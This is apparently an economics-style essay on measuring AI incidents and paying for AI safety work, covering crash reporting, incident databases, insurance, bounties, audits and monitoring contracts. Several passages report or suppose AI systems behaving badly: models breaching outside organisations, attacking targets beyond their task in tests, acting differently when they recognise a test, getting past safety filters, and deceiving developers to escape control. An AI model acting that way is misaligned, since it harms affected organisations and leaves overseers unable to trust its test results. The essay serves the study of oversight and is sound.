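Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report their crashes, and the federal government has done so since 2021. Even compulsory reports need a lot of work before crashes can be counted. Jang reduced 3,773 filings to 2,668 separate crashes on public roads. In 2025 the federal government also raised the threshold for reporting minor damage, so a fall in the raw number of reports that year wouldn't necessarily mean the cars were safer.

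Some data fields mislead readers who don't know the industry. Towing is normally a sign of a serious crash, but taxi companies also tow self-driving cars that can't resume driving by themselves. Only the self-driving car was towed in 791 of the crashes, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, self-driving cars appeared to have 10 times the human share of serious reversing crashes, but no such crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

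Operators also write the accounts of their own crashes. Jang used a language model to classify these accounts and checked the results against coded data on which part of each car was hit. The coded data showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model classified only seven of them that way. Jang attributes the discrepancy to the companies' wording. Most databases of other AI incidents lack the coded data needed for such a check.

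### Incident databases for general-purpose AI

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting schemes for systems such as chatbots and AI agents. They found that, as of July 2025, experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident. Their working definition includes events that caused harm and near misses that could have. A definition limited to events that caused harm would exclude a case where an AI agent enters a computer system without permission but damages nothing.

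The best-known databases, such as the AI Incident Database, rely on volunteers to submit cases, often from the news. Wei and Heim consider these databases a good first step but say they often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. Most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, but the developers of AI systems hold the logs.

As of November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting rules specifically for general-purpose AI. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety and security incidents to the state, and provides a hotline for the public. The European rules, once in force, will cover "serious incidents", while China's require companies to report illegal content. A combined total of reports from all four places would mean little because the rules cover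 different things.

Any such count also lacks a denominator. The number of reports is

reports = use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents reported

Suppose a database receives 200 reports of AI incidents one year and 400 the next. If AI use has grown fivefold and people still report the same share of incidents, the number of incidents per use has fallen by 60%. As with workplace injuries, the extra reports could also come from people reporting a larger share of incidents.

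The right unit of use isn't obvious either. A one-line question and a week of unsupervised work by an agent each count as one task, but the agent has far more opportunities to cause harm. Counting tokens would reflect the length of the work but not what the agent has permission to access or change.

The human baseline is missing too. Wei and Heim mention a system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Programmers sometimes do that as well, but they don't file anything like a police report, so nobody can say how many deletions to expect from an AI agent that is as careful as a person.

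Better reporting rules would help, but they involve a trade-off. Wei and Heim say that some schemes help an industry learn and others hold companies accountable, but that few do both, because people who fear a fine are less willing to report. In US aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting scheme for the regulator. People in the industry trust NASA because it doesn't regulate airlines and can keep reporters anonymous. Such a scheme can reveal many hazards, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

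### Incidents that came to light months later

Several serious cases in 2026 became public months after they happened. Anadolu Agency reported in July that, according to Anthropic, its Claude models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed a case from May. Also in September, SBS News reported a June intrusion into an Australian government portal.

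A count of confirmed incidents on June 30 would have missed all of these. A contract that rewarded a low count for the second quarter could have paid out in July, and the payment could have looked like a mistake by September even if everyone had reported honestly.

An incident may come out late because nobody noticed it at first, or because the company needed time to investigate or to decide what to publish. Insurers face the same problem with late claims. If their records show that customers usually report 60% of a year's accidents by the end of that year, and they have 30 claims so far, they estimate a final total of 50. This method requires a long record of delays under stable rules. For AI incidents, a few delays of three or four months are not enough data, and they probably understate the usual delay, since an incident that takes two years to come out is still unknown.

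Anthropic's disclosure also leaves unclear what should count as one incident. Three organisations suffered a breach and several models were involved, but the cause was a similar kind of mistake in setting up tests, so the breaches could reasonably count as one incident or three. If the contract paid $5 million for each incident avoided, the choice of definition would change the payment by $10 million.

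A safety measure can also raise the number of recorded incidents by making them easier to find. Suppose a company has 10 incidents a year and notices two of them. It then hires a provider whose monitoring system prevents four and detects five of the remaining six. The company is safer, but its recorded incidents have risen from two to five, so using the earlier count as a baseline would make the provider look harmful. The parties could avoid this by first running the monitor without letting it intervene, which would give them a baseline from the same detector. However, they would have to accept some preventable incidents during that period.

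### Failure rates in simulated tests

Developers and government institutes can count how often a model does something harmful without waiting for incidents, by putting it in a simulated situation many times. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested two OpenAI models. In full simulation, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task without being asked to in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

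Because the number of runs is known, these rates have ordinary confidence intervals. If each model had 48 runs, the rates would correspond to 14 and 3 failures, with 95% intervals of about 18% to 43% and 2% to 17%. With 480 runs each, the intervals would narrow to about 25% to 33% and 4% to 9%.

A client can also keep a copy of a model for comparison, unlike an old boiler. It can run the copy with and without a safety measure, in the same situations, as often as it likes, and so measure the baseline instead of estimating it. If the model fails in 6.3% of runs without the measure, about 700 runs with it and 700 without would usually be enough to detect a halving of that rate, and the client might finish them in days.

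Those runs have to cover many situations, because a model that fails once in a situation tends to fail there again. If the client runs 10 situations 70 times each, with a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same situation, the 700 runs give about as much information as 32 independent ones. Adding situations would help much more than adding repetitions, which would barely help.

To turn a failure rate in tests into an incident rate, the client needs to know how often the tested situation arises in real use. If a system carries out 10 million tasks a year and one in a million resembles the test, a failure rate of 29.2% implies about three incidents a year. If one in 10,000 does, it implies 292. The relative improvement from a safety measure may carry over to real use even when the absolute number doesn't, so a client could learn that a measure halves a certain kind of failure without knowing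 whether that prevents one incident a year or a hundred.

Test conditions may also differ from conditions in use. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off when the institute tested Astra. That makes sense for finding out what the model itself tends to do, but customers use the model with safeguards on. A client that wanted to know the risk of the finished product would have to test all of it, including the filters, the permissions and the people who monitor it.

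A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Suppose it would cause harm in 12% of real cases but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, it causes harm in 6% of all tests. If the next version recognises 90%, the measured rate falls to 1.2%, an apparent improvement of 80% with no change in real behaviour. The measured rate can also be too high, when a model treats an obviously artificial situation as a game and does things that it wouldn't do in a real company's systems. More realistic tests reduce both errors, but the people running them can't be certain that the model doesn't recognise them as tests.

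Finally, a baseline stops being valid when the developer changes the model. Suppose a client had measured a failure rate of 6.3% for Sol, agreed on that as the baseline, and then switched to Astra. A provider that halved Astra's failure rate would still leave it at about 15%, more than twice the baseline. The parties would have to measure again with the new model, which would be possible only if the contract gave them access to it without the provider's safeguards. Energy contracts need a similar non-routine adjustment for a new building, but this one might be needed every few months.

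Waymo's figures have the same weakness. They combine the miles driven on every version of the software, because splitting them by version would leave too few for each. The figures are good evidence about the service so far, but Waymo relies on separate tests before releasing new software.

### Why copies of a model are not separate observations

Copies of an AI model have the same trained parameters, so whatever confuses one will tend to confuse the rest. If a self-driving car passes a stopped school bus because of its software, every car in the fleet will probably do the same in that situation. Human drivers' mistakes are more or less separate. One driver falling asleep doesn't make the others more likely to, and one driver passing a stopped school bus reveals little about other drivers.

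Copies do provide separate information about the situations they meet. Waymo's cars encounter different streets, pedestrians and drivers every day, so it is reasonable to treat most of their crashes as independent, and the intervals in the table above depend on that assumption. But extra cars don't provide a larger sample of models, because they all test one set of software at a time, however many miles they drive.

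Suppose a developer releases four versions of a model. Three of them cause one serious incident per 100 million tasks, and the fourth has a flaw that raises its rate to 100 per 100 million. A billion tasks with the first version would produce about 10 incidents, enough to estimate its rate fairly well, but would give almost no warning about the fourth. To learn how often new versions turn out badly, the developer would need records from many versions, and it has only four.

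Copies of a model can also fail at the same time, if they all receive a bad update or someone discovers an input that defeats the model's safeguards. If 1,000 companies use the model and one flaw causes all the failures, their pooled records provide no more evidence than a single company's, and a year with 1,000 incidents could follow a decade with none.

Using several different models would reduce this dependence but probably not remove it. Developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods, so their models can share weaknesses. But the shared design also lets a developer correct a flaw in every copy at once, which no one can do for human drivers.

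### Catastrophes with no record

The most serious harms feared from AI, such as the release of a new biological weapon or a loss of control over powerful systems, have never happened, so there is no past rate to calculate. The systems of 2020 couldn't have caused such harms, so the years they ran without one aren't evidence about the systems of 2026. Wei and Heim cite normal accident theory, according to which severe failures are inevitable in complex systems over time, but the theory doesn't include an estimate of how long they take to occur.

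An expected loss is easy to calculate once someone supplies the probability. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If the chance is one in 100, it is $10 billion. A measure that halved the risk would save $50 million a year under the lower assumption and $5 billion under the higher one. Informed people could hold either view, and a year without a catastrophe would barely narrow their disagreement, because such a year is very likely under both.

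Tests can measure some of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, such as how often a model can carry out a dangerous task and how often it attempts to without permission. A fall in either rate is valuable. But estimating how many catastrophes this would prevent also requires the probability of every other step, including how people would respond, and there are no observations of those steps.

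## Contracts for AI safety work and what they could pay for

Without a record of AI catastrophes, nobody can calculate how many a safety measure has prevented. This leads to a simple argument against outcome-linked contracts for AI safety work:

1. A client that pays for results needs a verifiable measure of the losses its provider has avoided.
2. For the incidents that matter most, no such measure exists.
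3. No proxy measure is close enough to avoided losses to replace it.

If all three premises are true, clients can only pay for hours or tasks and hope the work helps. But each premise has exceptions, and together these cover a good deal of the work AI companies might want to buy.

### Paying someone else to bear the cost of incidents

The chemical suppliers paid for the chemicals themselves, so they profited from cutting waste without anyone having to calculate the savings. An AI company could try the same approach by paying another firm a fixed fee to bear the cost of its incidents. Like a boiler insurer, the firm would keep whatever it saved by preventing them.

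The two companies need a rough estimate of future losses to agree on a fee, but they can disagree about the estimate and still sign the contract. Afterwards they only have to verify the incidents that happen. The first premise is therefore not true in general.

The arrangement works only if the AI company has a cost to hand over. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm, and the developer loses little unless the law makes it pay compensation. The firm taking on the cost also needs enough money to cover it. A small safety provider could never cover a $1 billion claim, but an insurer could cover far more than the provider could.

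Insurance creates its own moral hazard, and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh it. Insurers can inspect customers, make them pay part of each loss, charge them more if they take risks, or refuse to cover them unless they take certain precautions. Cyber insurers, for example, often require customers to use more than a password to log in.

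Trout expects insurers to add little where companies already have strong reasons to be careful, as with small accidents that annoy paying customers. He sees more room for improvement with catastrophes that harm outsiders, because AI developers are racing each other for customers, their safety research also benefits competitors, and their founders may be overconfident.

Developers may also be unable to pay for the harm they cause. Trout estimates that insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company. He judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay damages of that size themselves, while smaller AI companies would probably go bankrupt. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more money. He used finances from 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion, so his judgements about individual companies are out of date.

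### What kind of insurer would prevent losses

Most of the successes Trout found involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. Specialist insurers also do well. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and sets each plant's premium partly by what the inspectors find. It also has a monopoly on some compulsory cover. An insurer with competitors has less reason to pay for safety improvements, because a rival can offer the customer a lower price once the customer is safer.

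Liability law also affects an insurer's incentive to improve safety. Courts often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry then has reason to bring the worst companies up to the usual standard, but little reason to raise that standard, because customers who fell short of a higher one would be easier to sue. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

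He recommends that governments require a few developers of the most advanced models to insure against named catastrophic risks, with limits of about $2 billion or more. Developers could not use "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because a captive would do little to restrain its owner. They could form a mutual instead. If they failed to, the government could make insurers cover them jointly.

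Some compulsion would probably be necessary. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects a few to offer coverage limits of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly premium of roughly 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects too few insurers to offer limits much above $500 million.

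At 8%, the premium would pay for a total loss every twelve or thirteen years. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. The higher price may reflect a greater danger, but insurers also charge more when they don't know how large a risk is.

Critics doubt that insurers can tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Trout agrees that this will be difficult, but replies that insurers can still base premiums on easily checked characteristics, such as a company's size and the industries it serves. That could discourage developers from releasing products too widely. Such pricing is much less useful for selling safety work, because a developer whose premium depends on its size gets no discount for hiring a good safety provider. The insurer would have to require particular precautions, and so would have to know which ones work.

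The policy limit also caps how much an insurer can save from a safety measure. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion catastrophe, a measure that halved a one-in-10,000 annual risk was worth $50 million a year. An insurer with a $2 billion limit would save only $100,000 a year, so it wouldn't pay $1 million a year for the measure for that saving alone. Trout accepts that nobody can insure against human extinction, but he expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to reduce the risk of larger ones. That is plausible if both would start with the same kinds of failure.

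Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, although it didn't fund the research. His proposal is based on economic theory and experience in other industries. He makes a good case that an insurer could reward prevention without measuring avoided losses, as long as the law holds someone liable for the harm and the harm isn't much larger than the policy limit.

### Errors common enough to count

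The second premise concerns only the incidents that matter most, and much AI safety work aims at smaller, more frequent ones. Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, modelled software that diagnoses Covid-19 from medical samples. It can raise a false alarm about a healthy patient or miss an infected one. They value a false alarm at the work lost in quarantine. They assume that quarantine lasts ten days and that working at home cuts a patient's daily output of $250 by 20%, so a false alarm costs $500.

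Suppose a group of clinics tests 100,000 healthy people and 10,000 infected people a year, and the software is wrong about 5% of each. If a provider cuts the false alarms from 5,000 to 4,000, that saves $500,000, and the provider earns $250,000 at a 50% share. To check the count, the clinics can give a random sample of patients a more reliable test.

The contract has to cover both false alarms and missed infections, because the provider can reduce one by increasing the other. The software reports a probability of infection, and a result counts as positive if it is above a chosen threshold. If the provider raises the threshold, false alarms may fall by 1,000 while missed infections rise from 500 to 600. If each missed infection costs $10,000, the clinics lose $1 million from the additional missed infections and save $500,000 from the reduction in false alarms, but a provider paid only for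 reducing false alarms still collects its $250,000.

Even here, a single flaw in the software can affect everyone at once. Ge and Zhu cite an average of 0.744 minutes for the software to read a scan and 3.623 minutes for a doctor, so 100 machines could read nearly 500 times as many scans as one doctor in the same time. The clinics could pay a share of the savings from fewer routine errors and insure separately against a failure that affects every machine.

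A savings-share contract is therefore practical for errors like these if the client can define and count them, and can compare the system with and without the provider's work. The Pentagon's pilot with Red Cell Partners applies the same payment rule to AI, but it pays vendors for reducing existing bills rather than for preventing harm.

By Trout's reasoning, though, companies already have good reasons to fix frequent errors, because customers notice them and can leave. So savings-share contracts are easiest to write for the harms that companies neglect least, and clients need proxy measures for the rest.

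### Bounties for flaws

Under a bounty, a client pays an outsider for each confirmed flaw in a system. The finder shows how to cause the failure and the client reproduces it, so they rarely have to argue about whether the flaw exists.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack filters meant to stop its Claude model from helping with chemical weapons. It offered $10,000 to the first person to get past all eight levels of the test and $20,000 to the first to do so with a single method. Four people passed every level, and Anthropic paid a total of $55,000.

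A bounty rewards finding flaws but not fixing them. An unclaimed bounty is also little assurance that a system is safe. A researcher who values her time at $100 an hour might expect to need 200 hours for a 25% chance of winning $20,000. Looking for the flaw would cost her $20,000 of her time and earn her $5,000 on average, so she won't look, even if the system is weak.

Researchers can split one flaw into several reports or wait for a higher reward before revealing it. The client can also cheat by claiming that it already knew about a flaw. Paying once for each underlying cause prevents splitting, though someone has to decide which reports share a cause.

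The client could also deduct some of the bounties from the fee of the company that built the filters. The company would then earn more by making the filters hard to break, and the deductions would depend on whether outsiders break them rather than on the company's own reports.

### Research milestones and deferred pay

Some safety problems don't yet have a solution to test, so a client may want to pay for research progress. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a US non-profit, offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals on how to get an AI system to report the information it has, even when its training might reward a misleading answer. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of up to $20,000, plus smaller sums for honourable mentions.

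The centre judged the entries itself, so the prizes rewarded ideas that its researchers found promising. A more objective milestone might be a monitor that detects 95% of sabotage attempts in a published test. But the provider could tune its monitor to that test, and the monitor might do much worse against other attempts.

Payment in stages can also give the provider a reason to stop before the hardest stage. Suppose a project has four milestones worth $250,000 each. The first three cost $100,000 each to reach, while the last costs $600,000 and has a 50% chance of success. The provider will collect $750,000 for the first three and stop, because attempting the last would cost $600,000 and bring in only $125,000 on average. The client would have to offer at least $1.2 million for the last milestone to make it worth attempting.

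With deferred pay, the client puts part of the fee in a separate account and takes it back if an incident happens within a set period. Banks do something similar with senior employees' bonuses. Because the money is in the account, the client can recover it even if the provider goes out of business. The delay also leaves time to discover hidden incidents.

However, the amount at stake is often too small, as it is when a provider can't afford the penalty. If a provider earns $1 million a year and the client holds back 30% for three years, the account eventually contains $900,000. Care that lowers the annual chance of an incident by five percentage points protects only $45,000 of the provider's money a year on average.

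A provider can also hide an incident until the period ends or blame it on the client. The contract could let the client reclaim the money only if an investigation finds that the provider neglected its duties. This protects careful providers from bad luck, but it works only if the provider keeps honest records and the client can inspect them.

### Contracts that pay for test results

Economists and computer scientists have recently worked out how to pay for AI services according to test results. In the situations they analyze, the client wants answers from an expensive AI model but can't see which model the provider uses, so the provider can save money by substituting a cheaper one.

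Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, show that the best payment rule has the same form as a statistical test of which model produced the answer. If the provider can't owe the client money, the smallest maximum payment that makes it use the better model is

payment = extra cost of the better model / (1 − the test's two error rates)

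The error rates are the chance that the cheap model passes and the chance that the better one fails. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, give figures for two versions of Claude on a set of programming tasks. The better model costs $27.03 a task and succeeds 61% of the time, while the cheaper one costs $8.05 and succeeds 50% of the time. A client that pays for each success would have to pay

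$18.98 / (1 − 0.50 − 0.39) = about $173

The better model succeeds on 61% of tasks, so the client pays about $105 a task on average, nearly four times what the task costs the provider. If the success rates were 90% and 30%, a payment of $32 for each success would be enough, and the client would pay about $28 a task on average. A contract can still pay for results when the test is noisy, but it can be very expensive.

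Better tests also cost money. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts that let the client run a cheap check first and pay for a thorough one only when the first result justifies it. In one experiment with question-answering data, the cheap check was the length of the answer, and only short answers went on to a costly comparison with a reference answer. The contract paid 47 cents for each short answer judged better than the reference and 3 cents for each long answer. Assuming each answer better than the reference was worth $2, the client was 14% better off than under the best contract without this flexibility.

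Inspection can also cost as much as the client would otherwise gain from the contract. In an example from the same paper, good work is worth $2 to the client and costs the provider $1, but the client has to spend $1 to find out whether the work is good, so the client gains nothing.

Random checks are cheaper, but the rarer they are, the larger the reward or penalty has to be, and there is a limit to what real clients and providers can pay.

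Velasevic and colleagues consider a client that can leave at any time, as most subscribers can. This breaks some sensible-looking contracts:

- Payment per success fails if the client leaves after the first success. The provider then receives one payment whichever model it uses. Getting there costs about $44 on average with the better Claude model and $16 with the cheaper one.
- Payment only if every task succeeds fails if the client leaves after the first failure. The provider then earns nothing from either model, so it uses the cheaper one.
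- A monthly fee fails even if the client stays, because the provider earns the same amount for worse work.

Their solution is to pay the provider a fixed sum at the end if the whole record of successes and failures is at least as likely under the better model as under the cheaper one. With the Claude figures, each success multiplies the odds in favour of the cheaper model by 0.50/0.61, or 0.82, and each failure multiplies them by 0.50/0.39, or 1.28. The provider gets paid if the product is 1 or less when the client leaves, which requires success on at least about 56% of tasks, or six out of ten.

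An honest provider will sometimes lose its pay through bad luck. If the client refuses payment only when the product exceeds 20, the chance of this is at most 5%, no matter when the client leaves. But a cheating provider also gets paid more often, so the client has to offer a larger sum to make honesty worthwhile.

All three papers concern the quality of AI services, such as answering questions and fixing software, rather than avoided catastrophes. They assume the client can score the work and knows something about how often good and bad providers pass. The client also needs enough bargaining power to set the terms, which a small customer of a large AI company may lack. The papers' methods could still apply to safety work that a client can test repeatedly.

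### Audits and the Illinois law

A client can also pay a provider for taking the precautions it promised, rather than for avoiding incidents, once an independent auditor confirms that the provider took them. For example, the auditor could check that the provider reviewed every alarm within an hour and tested each new version of a model before release.

According to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a new Illinois law will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The requirement covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers.

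New York's law requires only one independent audit, when a developer becomes large enough to qualify, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The Illinois law covers only a handful of companies, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), but it may cover more as computing becomes cheaper. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though the law would cover their developers only if they also met its revenue test.

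Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer complies. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) says the developer must publish a summarised, redacted report and share it with the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The audits therefore reward developers for keeping their promises. Because developers write their own frameworks, they can make compliance easier by promising less. The law limits this by requiring every framework to cover certain subjects, such as protecting unreleased models from theft, but a developer can still set itself an easy standard for each one.

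OpenAI endorsed the bill. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", WTOP News reports. This objection is strongest where an auditor has to judge whether a precaution is adequate, and much weaker where the auditor checks whether a promised test took place. Parties that want to link pay to an audit should therefore choose facts that two competent auditors would report the same way.

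The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. A flat fee helps because it doesn't depend on the findings, but a lenient auditor may still win more business. A second firm could repeat a random sample of the checks, and the original auditor could lose part of its fee for any serious fault it missed.

Developers will also have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer outside a test to escape control, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The reporting rule could give contracts a shared definition of an incident. But if pay depended on having few incidents, the parties would have a reason to hide them, as workers with a safety bonus do.

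### Three ways to pay for monitoring

Suppose a company's AI agents carry out a million tasks a year. Without monitoring, they would cause a serious incident once every two years on average, and each incident would cost $5 million. The company hires a provider to watch the agents and stop harmful actions.

Careful monitoring costs the provider $600,000 a year and stops 90% of would-be incidents, while careless monitoring costs $300,000 and stops 60%. The company's expected loss falls from $2.5 million a year to $250,000 with careful monitoring, or to $1 million with careless monitoring. Careful monitoring therefore saves the company an expected $750,000 a year more than careless monitoring and costs the provider an extra $300,000. The company can't see how carefully the provider works, and the provider can't pay the company anything back.

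**Payment by incident count.** The company could pay a bonus for each year without an incident. If incidents follow the Poisson distribution, the chance of such a year is 95.1% with careful monitoring and 81.9% with careless monitoring. Being careful raises the provider's chance of a bonus by only 13.2 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least

$300,000 / 0.132 = about $2.26 million

The company would pay this bonus in about 19 years out of 20, or $2.15 million a year on average, for work that costs $600,000. The provider also runs the system that detects incidents, so it could collect the bonus by not reporting an incident.

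**Payment for planted failures.** Alternatively, the company could secretly add 50 simulated harmful actions to the agents' work over the year (seeding). It would pay the provider $300,000, plus a bonus if the provider catches at least 38 of them. If the results are independent, a careful provider has a 99.9% chance of catching at least 38, and a careless one has a 1.3% chance. A bonus of $304,000 is enough to make being careful worthwhile for the provider. If each planted failure costs $2,000 to prepare, the company spends about $704,000 a year in total.

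Finally, the company could pay a fixed fee of $600,000 a year whatever happens. The contract is simple, but a provider that cares only about profit will do the careless work and keep $300,000.

| | Incident count | Planted failures | Fixed fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the company gets | Careful | Careful | Careless |
| Average payment, including tests | $2.15 million | $0.70 million | $0.60 million |
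| Expected loss from incidents | $0.25 million | $0.25 million | $1.00 million |
| Total cost to the company | $2.40 million | $0.95 million | $1.60 million |

Without monitoring, the total would be $2.5 million, so a bonus for avoiding incidents would use up nearly all the benefit. The fixed fee does better even though the provider works carelessly. The provider would work carefully for the fixed fee if it had at least $2.26 million to lose after an incident, or if its staff took enough pride in the job.

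The planted failures are clearly the better option in this example, but that depends on the provider not recognising them. Suppose a careless provider recognises half of them and makes sure to catch those, but still catches only 60% of the rest. It would then have an 85% chance of earning the bonus, and the company would pay almost as much as before for much worse protection. The company could reduce this risk by copying the format of real tasks and having someone outside the provider prepare the tests.

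The provider could also catch every planted failure by flagging far too many tasks. If it flags 5% of all tasks and each flagged task takes $10 of the company's time to review, the false alarms cost $500,000 a year. The contract should therefore charge the provider for false alarms.

Another weakness is that the company can plant only the kinds of failure it has thought of. A provider that catches 90% of those may catch far fewer of a new kind, and the test results won't show it. The company therefore still needs insurance or enough money of its own to cover those incidents. An insurer could use the same test results to set the premium, so the company would get a discount for hiring a careful provider.
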